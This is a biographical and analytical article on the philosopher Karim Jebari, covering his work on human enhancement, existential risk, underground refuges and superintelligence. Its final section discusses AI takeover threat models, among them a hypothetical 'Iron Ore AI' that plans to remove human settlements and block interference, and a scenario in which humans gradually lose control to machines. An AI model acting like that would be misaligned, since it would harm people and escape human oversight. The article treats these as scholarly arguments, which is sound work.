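# Karim Jebari: career, research and public role, from KTH to the Institute for Futures Studies

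## Training at KTH and posts at the Institute for Futures Studies

Karim Jebari is a Swedish philosopher and a researcher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. He received his doctorate in December 2014 from KTH Royal Institute of Technology, also in Stockholm. His work is broadly about how new technologies may affect people. He has written on brain implants, biological ways of making people morally better, artificial intelligence at work and in government, and ways humans might go extinct. Most of this is applied ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with particular practical decisions.

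### Philosophy among engineers

KTH is a technical university, and its philosophers work on subjects close to engineering. The university set up a Philosophy Unit only in 1999, which is now the Division of Philosophy in the School of Architecture and Built Environment. KTH's *About the Division of Philosophy* lists the philosophy of risk and the ethics of technology first among the division's research areas, before logic, decision theory and the philosophy of science.

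The thesis titles fit that order. KTH's *Dissertations*, the division's register, includes studies of the precautionary principle, radiation protection, traffic safety and workplace surveillance. A second series focuses on risk and safety, with theses on exposure limits for chemicals and safety reviews in the nuclear industry. The division suited a student who wanted to write about dangers from technologies that do not yet exist, though unlike many of his colleagues, he had no accident records or measured doses for the hazards he studied.

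The senior figure was Sven Ove Hansson. *Hansson Sven Ove*, a member page of the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology, lists him as professor of philosophy at KTH and chair of the department, with a special interest in environmental risk assessment, decision theory and belief dynamics (the logic of how a rational person revises opinions). His text for students, *Teknik och etik* ("Technology and Ethics"; Hansson, 2004), began with the question of whether technology is good, evil or neutral. The title of his 2009 article "From the casino to the jungle", listed in the philosophers' directory PhilPeople, sums up the problem that Jebari took over. Unlike a gambler at the roulette table, a traveller entering an unmapped jungle may not know the possible outcomes or their odds.

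Jebari used the term "technological uncertainty" in the title of his doctoral thesis. It means not knowing which outcomes a new technology may have, so that nobody can assign probabilities to all of them. This is a problem for decision theorists, who commonly rank options by expected value, E = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ, where each v is the value of one possible outcome, each p is its probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. If an outcome is missing from the list, the remaining probabilities still add up to 1, and the missing outcome adds nothing to E, however terrible it would be.

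Adding a line for "something nobody thought of" would require giving it a probability and a value, and it is hard to see what either would be based on. How often past technologies brought nasty surprises is a poor guide to the chance of one that would cause human extinction. In the abstract of a 2015 article, reproduced on PhilPeople, Jebari concludes that decision theory with a fixed model of possible outcomes cannot properly handle events of this kind.

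### Two theses and a defence

The register at KTH lists two theses by Jebari, a licentiate thesis in 2012 (number 42) and a doctoral thesis in 2014 (number 50). The licentiate is a Swedish research degree between the master's and the doctorate. It takes about two years of full-time study, half the nominal length of a doctorate, and ends in a shorter thesis. Some students stop there. It was the usual step toward a doctorate at the Division of Philosophy, where 19 of the 22 doctoral theses in the series up to and including Jebari's were by people who already had a licentiate thesis in it.

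His two theses show how the arrangement works. *Crucial Considerations* (Jebari 2012) collected three essays, on brain-machine interfaces (direct connections between a brain and a machine, made with electrodes), on a method for public discussion of them, and on moral enhancement. *Human Enhancement and Technological Uncertainty* (Jebari 2014) kept these three subjects and added four more essays, on topics ranging from new senses to unforeseen dangers. Articles matching six of the seven essays appeared in journals between 2013 and 2016, the first two more than a year before he defended the 2014 thesis.

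Human enhancement, the other half of the doctoral title, is the use of technology to raise human capacities beyond what health requires. The legal scholar Ana Nordberg draws nearly the same boundary in *Defining Human Enhancement*, where she writes of interventions that may exceed what health and well-being strictly need. Giving a drug to a patient with dementia to restore memory is treatment, while giving the same drug to a healthy student before an examination is enhancement. Applying the definition therefore requires a prior idea of health, which is difficult in cases such as the ordinary forgetfulness of a person of eighty. A remedy for that forgetfulness is enhancement if it is a normal part of ageing, but treatment if it is a disorder. The definition also leaves open whether the difference between treatment and enhancement matters morally.

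Jebari doesn't name his doctoral supervisor in the abstract of either thesis. Hansson is the natural guess, because he held the chair in the department and both abstracts name him as co-author of the second essay, but this is conjecture.

Jebari defended the doctoral thesis on 12 December 2014. At a Swedish defence, which is open to the public, an outside opponent questions the candidate and a separate committee decides whether the thesis passes. Jebari's opponent was Sarah Chan, a bioethicist at the University of Manchester, according to the notice in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Human enhancement and technological uncertainty* (2014).

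### From the Prime Minister's Office to a research foundation

Both the university and the Institute for Futures Studies advertised the event. The institute's *About us* traces its origin to a 1960s debate about how present ways of living affect future generations. Several countries founded institutes for futures studies in response, and the Swedish government did so in 1973. The Swedish institute was at first part of the Prime Minister's Office and became an independent research foundation in 1987.

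The institute's independence is limited because the government appoints its board and pays it a subsidy. The board appoints a director, who writes a research programme and heads it for four to six years. Researchers hold posts within the programme, paid from the subsidy or from grants from research councils and other funders. The institute can therefore change its subjects and much of its staff every few years, which is hard for a university department to do. Besides research, its task is to stimulate public discussion of threats and possibilities in society's future, and it expects its researchers to take part in debates and visit politicians and companies.

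The date Jebari joined the Institute for Futures Studies is undocumented. His profile there gives the month of his doctorate and then turns to his current interests. For a time he belonged to both KTH and the institute. On 8 December 2014, four days before his thesis defence, the institute published *Human enhancement* (2014), a podcast interview about the thesis, and introduced him as "Karim Jebari at the Institute for Futures Studies". The institute's news item *Human enhancement and technological uncertainty*, also published before the defence, used the same description but also called him a graduate student. The Swedish magazine Modern Filosofi (2014) interviewed him that year and presented him as a doctoral student at KTH. He must therefore have had some attachment to the institute by early December 2014, but it is unclear whether he already held a salaried post.

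The magazine interview is also an early example of how Jebari reasons about extreme outcomes. Asked what would happen if people stopped ageing, he answered that age is the leading cause of death and that without it the world's population would grow by 100,000 people a day. Feeding them would take a new green revolution, one that didn't add to nitrogen pollution, carbon dioxide emissions or ocean acidification. Much would depend on the form of the treatment. Surgery would be expensive and spread slowly, whereas a pill would be cheap, and he thought no government could forbid it. The most extreme possibility was what he called an existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out as a species.

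The last step is the weak one. A hundred thousand people a day is about 36 million a year, less than half of world population growth in 2014. Even a terrible famine would be far from extinction. But the interview also explains why he considers such remote cases. Limiting births could keep the population stable, he said, and this might be better for people now alive, but not for those who would never exist.

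Philosophers who count losses beyond the deaths themselves consider human extinction worse than its death toll suggests. This is the usual reason for giving existential risk its own name. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's ability to create value, for example through a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Extinction risk covers only the first of these. In 2014 and 2015, Jebari used the broader term to mean only extinction. In the magazine, he equated existential catastrophe with extinction, and in the 2015 abstract he described existential risks as those that "threaten the continued existence of mankind".

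### Researcher, 2014 to the present

Jebari joined the institute when it was small and about to grow, though the exact date is unclear. Gustaf Arrhenius, a moral and political philosopher, took over as director in 2014. According to Stockholm University's *Gustaf Arrhenius appointed as new director of the Institute for Futures Studies*, he planned several programmes, including one on new technologies. The institute's research programme had 18 staff at the end of 2014 and 57 in 2017, according to its annual report, *Årsredovisning 2017*. By 2024 the whole institute employed 108 people. Jebari's title has not changed as the institute has grown. His profile, the blog of the institute's AI group and PhilPeople all list him simply as a researcher, so his career since the doctorate is easier to describe by project than by rank.

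Artificial intelligence became prominent in Jebari's work in the first years. In *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), Jebari and Joakim Lundborg examined the assumptions behind the claim that superintelligent machines are a major existential risk, which they took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence is a machine that surpasses human intelligence across a wide range of skills, so a program that can only beat every human at chess does not qualify. Jebari and Lundborg also wrote about whether a game-playing system could become a more general kind of agent.

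In 2019 the Institute for Futures Studies made AI the main subject of its theme on new technologies, and in September it opened a centre to study AI's effects on society, according to its *Verksamhetsrapport 2019* (2020). The researchers also started a blog, AI Futures. In his introduction there, Jebari gives his main interests as the risks and possibilities of AI, global catastrophic risks and humanity's long-term future.

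The colleagues listed with him on that page come from several disciplines. Pontus Strimling, who leads the theme, is an economist who builds mathematical models of cultural change. Emma Engström, an environmental modeller with a KTH doctorate, works on predicting how AI applications spread. Olle Häggström is a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology who has turned in recent years to the social consequences of future technologies. Like Jebari, the philosopher Björn Lundgren published his doctoral thesis in the KTH series. He received his doctorate in 2018 and then led a project at the institute on self-driving cars, in which Hansson took part.

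In his profile, Jebari lists ongoing work on AI and the future of work, the responsibility gap (the problem of who answers for harm when a machine acts and no human was in control), dealings with a hypothetical extraterrestrial civilisation, the individual's duty to reduce their carbon footprint, and the moral values at stake in terraforming (making other planets habitable). He also lists a book on the climate crisis and the future of humanity. The profile is undated, but he has published on two of these topics: a 2024 article on extraterrestrial civilisations in *The Monist*, and Jebari and Furendal (2023) in *The Future of Work*. He wrote the second with Markus Furendal of Stockholm University, who works on the philosophy of work and the global governance of AI.

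Furendal has also published with Eva Erman, who leads the project in which Jebari now works. Erman is a professor of political science at Stockholm University who works on democratic theory, and Stockholm University's *Eva Erman* also lists her as editor-in-chief of the journal *Ethics & Global Politics*. She co-wrote one of her books with Niklas Möller, whose doctoral thesis on risk and safety is number 33 in the KTH series. Jebari is very probably employed by a six-year project that she started at the institute in 2024. It studies how automating public-sector work with AI affects the decisions that authorities make and their democratic legitimacy, roughly their right to decide on citizens' behalf. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Verksamhetsrapport 2024* (2025) describes the project as the largest addition to the institute's AI research that year, funded by the Swedish Research Council.

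Jebari had already written on machine learning and the legitimacy of public authorities, so the appointment continues his earlier work. He combines it with work at the institute's Mimir Center, which studies humanity's long-term survival. The institute's present research programme ends in 2026, while a six-year grant from 2024 should last until about 2030.

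## The doctoral essays on human enhancement and unforeseen dangers

Four of the seven essays in Jebari's doctoral thesis are about human enhancement. The other three are about healthcare priorities, extinct species, and unforeseen dangers to humanity.

### Brain-machine interfaces and public deliberation

Jebari (2013), in *Brain Machine Interface and Human Enhancement*, surveyed existing and emerging kinds of brain-machine interface and the ethical problems they were likely to raise in the following decades. He cites Judith Jarvis Thomson's "The right to privacy", which is relevant to devices that read the brain. Electrodes that pick up signals to move an artificial arm also record brain activity, and whoever holds the record may learn things the patient never chose to tell. He also cites Walter Glannon's "Stimulating brains, altering minds", which is relevant to devices that stimulate the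 brain with electric current. Current that stops a tremor may also change the patient's mood or character, which can make it unclear whether a later wish to keep the device is really the patient's own. By 2017 ethicists had also written at length about stigma, responsibility and justice in connection with these devices, but had made few concrete recommendations.

Jebari and Hansson asked members of the public to assess the same technology in what they call a convergence seminar, a group discussion of a future technology built on scenarios. The seminar rests on hypothetical retrospection, a way of making decisions when the outcomes are uncertain. A person considering an option imagines several ways it could turn out, then looks back from each one and asks whether the choice was defensible, given what people could have known at the time. A good option remains defensible even in the futures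 where things went badly. Suppose a country permits memory implants without anyone asking about theft, and thieves later copy data from them. The country could not easily defend its decision by claiming that nobody could have known.

The seminar has three phases. Participants first divide into three scenario groups, each discussing a different possible future. They then form three convergence groups, each with members from all the scenario groups. With nine participants, each convergence group would have one person from each scenario group, and the three would have to agree on advice that makes sense in all three futures. Finally, everyone meets for a summary discussion.

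In 2013, Jebari and Hansson reported in *Science and Engineering Ethics* on five seminars about brain-machine interfaces. An earlier pilot of the seminar method, on nanobiotechnology, took place in Visby, Sheffield, Lublin and Porto. Participants wanted the technology to serve medicine, the environment and developing countries, but disagreed about how strictly to regulate companies. In a questionnaire, they said that both the scenarios and the other participants had influenced their advice. The method is meant to have this effect, but people who have just taken part in a long discussion may overstate how much it influenced them. A stronger test would compare their advice with that of a similar group who had talked without scenarios.

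### Three routes to moral bioenhancement

Moral bioenhancement means changing a person's behaviour, emotions or dispositions by biological means to make that person more moral. The handbook chapter *Moral Neuroenhancement* (2017) notes that people have long tried to improve themselves morally, and that only the means are new. In *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (2014), Specker, Focquaert and colleagues date the present debate to two 2008 papers, one by Thomas Douglas and one by Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu.

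In a 2014 paper in *Neuroethics*, Jebari distinguishes three kinds of moral enhancement. Behavioural enhancement, which the abstract on PhilPeople calls well known from science fiction, acts directly on conduct, for example through an implant that would freeze the arm of anyone about to throw a punch. Emotional enhancement, which prominent defenders of moral enhancement prefer, would strengthen or weaken particular feelings, for instance by damping a violent man's rage. Dispositional enhancement would change lasting tendencies such as empathy and inequity aversion, the dislike of unequal shares. Jebari recommends combining emotional and dispositional enhancement.

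Specker and colleagues list his article among those that discuss whether changing behaviour is enough, and whether what counts as an improvement depends on the situation. These two issues suggest a case for combining changes to emotion with greater empathy. The implant would leave its wearer as full of hate as before, and would also stop them from defending a child. Changing an emotion reaches the motive, but whether the emotion is appropriate depends on the situation. Less anger means fewer assaults and perhaps fewer protests against injustice. A person with more empathy can respond to the situation at hand, provided that rage does not overwhelm the empathy. Reducing anger and increasing empathy therefore each make up for a weakness in the other.

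Dispositional enhancement needs a definite target, and *Biomedical Moral Enhancement and the Problem of Core Moral Dispositions* objects that it has none. The paper argues that empathy is a concept from folk psychology, the everyday vocabulary people use to explain one another's conduct, and that neuroscientists have no agreed definition that would let them measure and then alter it. "Empathy" can mean sharing another person's distress, understanding it or wanting to relieve it. A successful swindler may be very good at understanding distress, and a drug that improved only that ability could make him worse. Jebari could reply that doctors relieve pain and depression, which are also everyday categories. But patients can report whether those treatments have worked, and nobody can say with the same authority that they have become a better person. The objection doesn't rule out dispositional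 enhancement, but a proposal for it would need a much more specific target than empathy.

Safety is a further difficulty. Fabiano (2018), in *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*, argues that moral dispositions are complex and fragile, so trying to improve them with technology is likely to have unexpected consequences. Specker and colleagues reviewed 85 publications and found remarkably little discussion of safety and side effects. They concluded that many authors overestimated what was feasible, and wanted ethicists to turn to realistic treatments for moral pathologies instead. They were criticising the whole debate rather than Jebari, but their criticism applies with some force to a proposal for two interventions at once, which may interact.

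### New senses, healthcare and lost species

The fourth essay is about senses that humans lack. Some fish detect electric fields, and bats navigate by echo. Jebari treats such abilities in other vertebrates as proof of what is biologically possible in humans. He discusses new forms of art and greater human diversity as possible benefits.

In *Disease prioritarianism* (2015), Jebari rejected the principle that healthcare should treat disease before any other problem. He argued that doctors should instead ask whether medicine can deal with a problem efficiently. An eighty-year-old's forgetfulness might then qualify for treatment without anyone deciding whether it is a disease.

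Many environmentalists believe that exterminating a species is wrong regardless of its usefulness to people, and that humanity has a collective responsibility not to do it. In the essay *Should Extinction Be Forever?*, Jebari (2015) inferred from these beliefs that causing an extinction leaves humanity with a duty to mitigate the harm, and that genetic engineering could allow it to do so by re-creating the species. The duty is prima facie, meaning that weightier duties can override it. The argument fails if the new animals would be copies of the lost species rather than members of it.

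### Why unforeseen causes defeat risk analysis

In *Existential Risks* (2014), Jebari proposed a way to protect humanity against causes of extinction that nobody has foreseen. He calls them black swan extinction events, after Nassim Nicholas Taleb's term for rare, high-impact events outside normal expectations. The article is probably his most widely read. PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy papers, has recorded more than 3,500 downloads of it, compared with about 200 for the article on brain-machine interfaces.

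In the article, unlike in its abstract, Jebari uses "existential catastrophe" in the wider sense that includes more than extinction, though his argument is only about extinction. He also uses "humanity" broadly, to mean all the sapient members of global civilisation, whether or not they are biologically human. Heavily enhanced descendants would therefore count as survivors.

His case for spending money on such a vague danger depends on how bad extinction would be. Like Derek Parfit and Carl Sagan, he holds that a catastrophe that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills 99 per cent, because it also prevents all later generations. If humanity lasted 10 million years, which he gives as about average for a successful mammal species, trillions of people could still live. Biologists often put the average for mammals nearer one million years, but this makes little difference to the argument,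 since a million years at roughly today's rate of 130 million births a year would still bring 130 trillion people. Some moral philosophers deny that possible lives add up in this way. Jebari answers that nobody can be sure of this, and that theories that add them up deserve at least some probability. This answer is risky, because any theory could then dominate a decision if it implied high enough stakes.

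Engineers who carry out a probabilistic risk analysis list the sequences of events that could make a system fail, estimate the probability of each, and combine the results. They therefore have the same trouble with missing outcomes as decision theorists. Jebari follows Hansson in thinking that this is a serious fault when analysing complex systems such as nuclear power plants, which typically fail through unforeseen circumstances, imperfect theory, heavier loads than anyone expected, or human error. Humanity might die out for similar reasons. His examples include geoengineering (deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate) by people who misunderstand the climate system, and a nuclear war at a time of unusual volcanic activity.

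Even a small chance that a risk analysis is wrong can greatly raise the overall estimate of the risk. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the true chance is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which is a thousand times the analyst's figure. This result depends almost entirely on the two one-in-a-thousand figures, which nobody has measured.

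### Safety factors and safety barriers

Jebari therefore turns to safety engineering, whose practitioners assume that systems will fail and accept lower performance to limit the damage. His colleagues had worked on the same ideas. Jonas Clausen Mork wrote a 2006 thesis on safety factors in policy making, and Niklas Möller, who wrote with Hansson on the principles of engineering safety, commented on Jebari's manuscript.

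A safety factor is the ratio of the greatest load a structure can bear to the load its users are allowed to put on it. If a bridge can bear 100 tons, the authorities may set the limit at 50 tons, a safety factor of 2, or at 10 tons, a factor of 10. The margin helps against rust, poor steel and miscalculation, so the engineers don't need to know which of these problems will occur.

Jebari regards humanity's large numbers and geographical spread as a safety factor, because few plausible catastrophes would kill so many people in so many places. From this point of view, population growth is desirable. He considers diversity another safety factor. Farmers who all keep the same fast-growing breed, for example, could lose most of their animals to one unknown pathogen. Since nobody can tell which kind of human diversity will matter, he concludes that any kind is worth having, other things being equal.

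The bridge analogy is loose here. Every hidden defect in a bridge lowers the load at which it breaks, and the engineer leaves a margin in that load. Humanity has no single quantity like this. A larger population may leave more survivors after an asteroid strike, but it also gives a disease more hosts and includes more people able to build a terrible weapon.

Safety barriers are a better fit. These are independent layers of protection, each meant to prevent a failure or limit its damage when other layers fail. Jebari gives the example of a medieval fortress, with its moat, high walls, boiling oil and secret escape routes. Each barrier should be sufficient on its own and differ from the others, so that whatever gets through one does not automatically get through the next. If three independent barriers each fail once in ten attacks, all three fail together once in a thousand, but if they share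 the same weakness, that rises to once in ten.

### The price of a Moon colony

A settlement on another world would be such a barrier, because most disasters on Earth would not reach it. Jebari estimates its cost from a plan for a lunar base with a crew of four. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, put the cost of that base at $35 billion, plus $7.35 billion a year to run it, not counting the development of a rocket that can land on the Moon. Jebari assumes that humanity would need at least 80 colonists to survive, roughly the number of people who first colonised the Americas, according to a genetic study. That is 20 crews of four, so the colony would cost $700 billion, plus $147 billion a year to run, which he rounds to $150 billion. He thinks the real cost could be two or three times as high.

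Both steps are doubtful. The genetic study estimated an effective population, a measure that is usually well below the actual number of people, so 80 colonists may be too few. Costs are also unlikely to rise in proportion to the crew, because a large base needs some things only once, such as the basic design and the communications system. If half of the $35 billion were fixed costs like these, a base for 80 would cost $17.5 billion + 20 × $17.5 billion = $367.5 billion, little more than half of Jebari's figure.

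Self-sufficiency changes the calculation more. The four-person base would depend on supplies from Earth, and so would a base 20 times larger. If a catastrophe killed everyone on Earth, its crew would die soon after. To survive, the colonists would need their own industry, for which Jebari adds a further, uncertain sum. But the annual $150 billion should then shrink as they need less from Earth, so the calculation fits a large outpost better than a colony that could save humanity.

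Jebari doubts that space colonies will be feasible in the next few decades, and not only because of the expense. He points out that weightlessness makes astronauts lose bone and muscle and weakens their immune systems, and that nobody knows whether a child could develop normally in the Moon's low gravity. Mars has about a third of Earth's gravity, but only 12 of some 43 missions sent there had fully succeeded.

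### Underground refuges

Jebari instead proposes a set of isolated, self-sufficient and permanently staffed underground refuges. They would be cut off from other people like a space colony, but much closer. They could be housed in old mines, caves or disused bunkers, far from cities and military targets, in places with little seismic activity and with groundwater safe from contamination. The survivors would also need good soil and a mild climate when they came out, though Jebari concedes that such land is rarely far from where people already live. Because earlier generations have used up the coal and oil that were easiest to reach, the refuges would store solar cells, manufacturing equipment, practical manuals and as much of the world's scientific knowledge as possible.

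This plan differs from Robin Hanson's in having permanent staff. Hanson suggested selling rights to a place in a shelter, partly because their price would show how likely investors thought a catastrophe was. Jebari objects that people who enter only when the alarm sounds may already be infected, if the catastrophe is a microbe with a long incubation period. His refuge would always hold about 150 people, which is Dunbar's number, a proposed limit to how many stable relationships one person can maintain. They would be between 18 and 40, with equal numbers of men and women, and a store of frozen fertilised eggs would add genetic variety. The state would draft them by lot, as Americans are called for jury duty, and replace them every year or so after a quarantine of at least a few weeks.

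Changing the crew every year partly undoes the refuge's protection. If a microbe spreads for six months before anyone falls ill, and quarantine lasts one month, anyone who enters quarantine during the first five months could carry it inside unnoticed. If the whole crew changes on one day each year, the chance that this day falls within those five months is 5/12, or about 42 per cent. With two refuges that changed crews six months apart, at least one would be protected from this microbe, because the five months could include only one of the two dates. A longer incubation period would require more refuges or longer stays.

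Jebari gives much attention to the residents' state of mind, since the survival of the species might depend on their getting along. Participants in Biosphere 2, an experiment in a sealed dome where food was short and oxygen fell, reportedly became depressed and split into factions. He recommends indoor gardens, exercise, useful work and plenty of space, which a growing population would need anyway. The first crews would provide some evidence on what works, but it would be limited because they would expect to go home within a year, unlike people who may be the last on Earth.

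Jebari requires that the residents be able to seal the door from inside and that the location be a state secret. The secret would be hard to keep if 150 new people learned it every year. To stop residents from leaving too early, he considers a temporary automatic lock, perhaps triggered by a dramatic fall in the global stock index, or a majority vote before anyone opens the door. The stock market is a poor trigger, because American shares lost more than a fifth of their value on a single day in October 1987 and no catastrophe followed. Jebari says that too little is known about how people would react to such rules.

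Growing food underground for 150 people would take close to two megawatts of electricity around the clock, on the reasonable assumption that about one per cent of the energy supplied to an indoor farm ends up as food. A small nuclear reactor could provide this, and Jebari suggests the Toshiba 4S, designed to run for 30 years without refuelling. But nobody had built one when he wrote, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the refuge needs only proven technology. Thirty years may also be too short, since he mentions a cobalt bomb that would leave lethal radiation for about 60. He also prefers highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons. He thinks every rich or middle-income country could afford a refuge, but secret stocks of this uranium in dozens of countries would create another danger.

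### Whether refuges are worth the money

Jebari estimates the refuge's cost by comparing it with an Ohio-class submarine, which has a nuclear reactor, a crew of 155 and a price of $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, the refuge would cost about a thirty-fifth as much as the Moon colony. He gives no running costs for the refuge, but they are unlikely to make it more expensive than the colony. At $50,000 each, 150 residents would cost $7.5 million a year, and a hundred times that would still be about half a per cent of the colony's $147 billion.

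A refuge would be cheaper than a Moon colony, but that alone does not make it worth building. It would save humanity only if a catastrophe killed everyone outside, the people inside survived, and they or their descendants repopulated the Earth. Jebari himself thinks few catastrophes would kill everyone, so the first condition would rarely be met. People on submarines, research stations and remote islands are already somewhat isolated, so a catastrophe is even less likely to kill everyone outside a refuge. Decentralised food stockpiles, which Jebari also considers promising, would help in the more likely case of a disaster with many survivors. Nick Beckstead, Seth Baum and Jacob Haqq-Misra, who commented on his drafts, published their own work on refuges in 2015.

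The strongest argument for refuges is the size of the loss they might prevent. If extinction would prevent 130 trillion lives, a $20 billion refuge that lowered its probability by one in a billion would save 130,000 lives in expectation, at about $150,000 each. Many governments pay more than that to prevent a road death. But the one-in-a-billion figure is a guess, and nobody knows how to improve it for unforeseen causes. At one in a trillion, the price per life would be about $150 million. Jebari turned to engineering because expected-value calculations can't deal with unknown causes, yet he needs such a calculation to show that refuges are a good use of money.

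## Artificial intelligence: the papers with Joakim Lundborg and the work that followed

Jebari wrote two papers on superintelligence with Joakim Lundborg, who is listed on the second at the banking-software company Meniga in Stockholm. In both, they accept that AI could be dangerous but disagree with Nick Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*, about how the danger would arise and how much time people would have to deal with it.

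### Techne and the speed of change

In an intelligence explosion, a machine would improve its own intelligence, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next, until it was far more intelligent than any human. In "The intelligence explosion revisited" (online 2018, print 2019), Jebari and Lundborg argue that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. They distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from techne, the ability to solve problems using all available means, including tools. A farmer with a tractor has more techne than an equally intelligent farmer with a hoe.

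Jebari and Lundborg argue that human intelligence has hardly changed over historical time, while human techne has grown enormously. Techne also varies more from person to person than intelligence does. Machines would therefore probably overtake human techne over a long period rather than suddenly, and human organisations could keep control of them. If so, people should look for ways to control AI and put less effort into strategies that assume control is impossible.

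The historical claim is mostly sound. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by roughly three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, but this was a small change compared with the move from ox-carts to aircraft. It is less clear that machine techne would have to grow as slowly as human techne. People had to invent each tool before they could use it, whereas a machine connected to the internet can use existing software, manuals and databases at once. The need for factories and laboratories would delay it longer, since existing ones have owners and new ones take years to build.

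The variation between people matters because Bostrom thinks a machine could pass through the human range quickly. He argues that the gap between the dullest and the cleverest person looks wide to us but is small compared with the range of possible minds. The human range is much wider on the scale of techne, so a machine might overtake a subsistence farmer long before it overtook the engineers at an aircraft manufacturer.

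But how long a machine takes to cross the human range also depends on how fast its techne grows. Suppose the most capable people have 1,000 times the techne of the least capable (an invented figure, since techne has no unit), and a machine's techne doubles at regular intervals. The machine needs about ten doublings to cross the range, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. That takes twenty years with one doubling every two years, or ten months with one a month. Believers in an intelligence explosion expect the doublings to come faster and faster, but differences between humans don't show whether they will.

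The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that expectation because he finds too little support for the growth assumptions behind it, according to MINT Lab's *Against the singularity hypothesis by David Thorstad in Philosophical Studies*. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change what AI systems can do within a short time, by enough to matter for safety. This is awkward for Jebari and Lundborg, because a change much slower than an intelligence explosion could still be too fast for a parliament or a regulator to respond to.

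The claim that a slow transition would lead to lasting human control also needs more support. The best reason to accept it is that large organisations have more techne than any individual, and the machines they own add to that techne. An AI system trying to escape control would have to outdo a company that was also using AI. But competing companies may hand decisions over to machines one at a time because each handover saves money. After twenty years, they might employ nobody able to take those decisions back.

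### Why AlphaZero would remain a board-game player

DeepMind's program AlphaZero became better than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2020) argue that such a program could not make itself into a general agent, one able to act in many different contexts. A dog is a general agent, while a thermostat is a very specialised one. Generality is separate from intelligence. Cats are very general but not superintelligent, and AlphaZero is superhuman at chess but can do little else.

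They describe two ways in which a general agent might appear without anyone intending it. In spontaneous emergence, which they attribute to Bostrom, a specialised system becomes general as a by-product of improving itself. In accidental emergence, researchers build a system that is general from the start, but mistake it for a specialised one because it isn't yet intelligent enough to do much. Jebari and Lundborg think accidental emergence unlikely, but their argument is only about spontaneous emergence:

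1. To act, an agent needs beliefs, which represent the world, and desires, which set what it tries to achieve.
2. An agent can acquire new beliefs by itself, but a new desire must derive from a desire it already has or come from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.
3. A general agent needs productive desires, which are desires that can direct behaviour across many contexts.
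4. Productive desires cannot derive from non-productive ones.
5. A specialised agent therefore cannot turn itself into a general agent, however intelligent it becomes.

The argument depends largely on the difference between beliefs and desires. A person can find out whether it is raining by looking out of the window, but can't come to want rain that way. In the preprint of the paper, Jebari and Lundborg say that an agent desires something if it is disposed to take whatever actions it believes are likely to bring that thing about. Desire in this sense doesn't imply feeling or consciousness. They are willing to ascribe beliefs and desires to anything, even a thermostat, if doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

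Jebari and Lundborg describe AlphaZero as having a desire to bring the pieces on a digital chessboard into a winning position. From this it can derive narrower desires, such as moving a pawn from d2 to d3. It has no desire to win chess matches. If it did, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it. A machine that wanted to make paperclips could come to want to play chess if beating AlphaZero would lead to more paperclips, but AlphaZero could never come to want paperclips, no matter how well it played.

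Jebari and Lundborg say that people could build general agents on purpose, so they warn against complacency. They conclude that monitoring and guiding AI development is feasible and desirable.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because a narrow aim often requires broad means. Someone whose only ambition is to visit Antarctica once will also want money, good health and a valid passport, and these wishes direct behaviour in far more situations than the trip does. Jebari and Lundborg could answer that the wish to see Antarctica was already productive, since it was able to produce the others. This would save the premise by making it true by definition, but then nobody could tell how productive a machine's desire is until the machine knew enough about the world to act on it.

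Jebari and Lundborg give an example of accidental emergence, a machine they call Iron Ore AI that is instructed to produce pig iron from iron ore. It seems specialised because it is not very intelligent. As it improves, it learns that there is plenty of ore under human settlements, and it starts planning to remove the settlements and stop people from interfering. Jebari and Lundborg reply that anyone is unlikely to build something so sophisticated by mistake, but they don't make the full case for this in the paper. Anyone relying on their argument for safety would need a way to tell in advance whether a system is like AlphaZero or like Iron Ore AI.

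### Objections from Linsefors, Ngo and Häggström

In the paper, Jebari and Lundborg answer an objection from the AI safety researcher Linda Linsefors. She argued that AlphaZero is an easy case for them because it has beliefs and desires only about a model, the board, and that a machine with desires about the real world might become general as it learned more. For example, a robotic lawnmower might discover that sticks jam it and infer a desire to remove the tree that drops them.

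Jebari and Lundborg reply that the mower's desires are narrower than the objection assumes. A Roomba vacuum cleaner seems to want a clean room, but its instruction is closer to "wander at random and turn after hitting something". They also see no fundamental difference between desires about a model and desires about the world. This is a good answer for the Roomba, but it doesn't cover a mower whose makers give it the aim of a tidy lawn and a program that can plan how to achieve one. Linsefors's objection depends on that kind of machine.

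Richard Ngo's *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* goes further and disputes the claim that an agent can get new desires only from old ones. If that were true, it would be hard to explain how the agent got its first desire. Ngo argues that desires can come from training. An optimiser, a procedure that adjusts a program's parameters to improve its results, can turn a program with no desires into one that tries to win the computer game StarCraft. The new desire comes from a change to the program, without reasoning from earlier desires.

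Jebari and Lundborg can call the optimiser an outside influence. They treat natural selection this way, and accept that it produced general agents from specialised ones. Ngo considers the boundary between program and optimiser arbitrary, because the two could equally count as one system. That system would start without general agency but might develop it during training if the environment were complex enough.

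This is the strongest objection, because developers produce nearly all modern AI systems by training, which is an "outside influence" able to create new desires. The argument still holds for a finished program that only reasons about its moves, such as AlphaZero during a match. A commenter on Ngo's post added that the paper ignores language models such as GPT-3, which might learn to behave like agents by predicting human-written text.

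Ngo also objects that Jebari and Lundborg misquote a standard definition of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Their version refers to an agent achieving its own goals, rather than goals in general. Ngo says that, under their version, a rock with the goal of behaving like a rock would be superintelligent. He is right about the definition, but the argument about desires works with either version.

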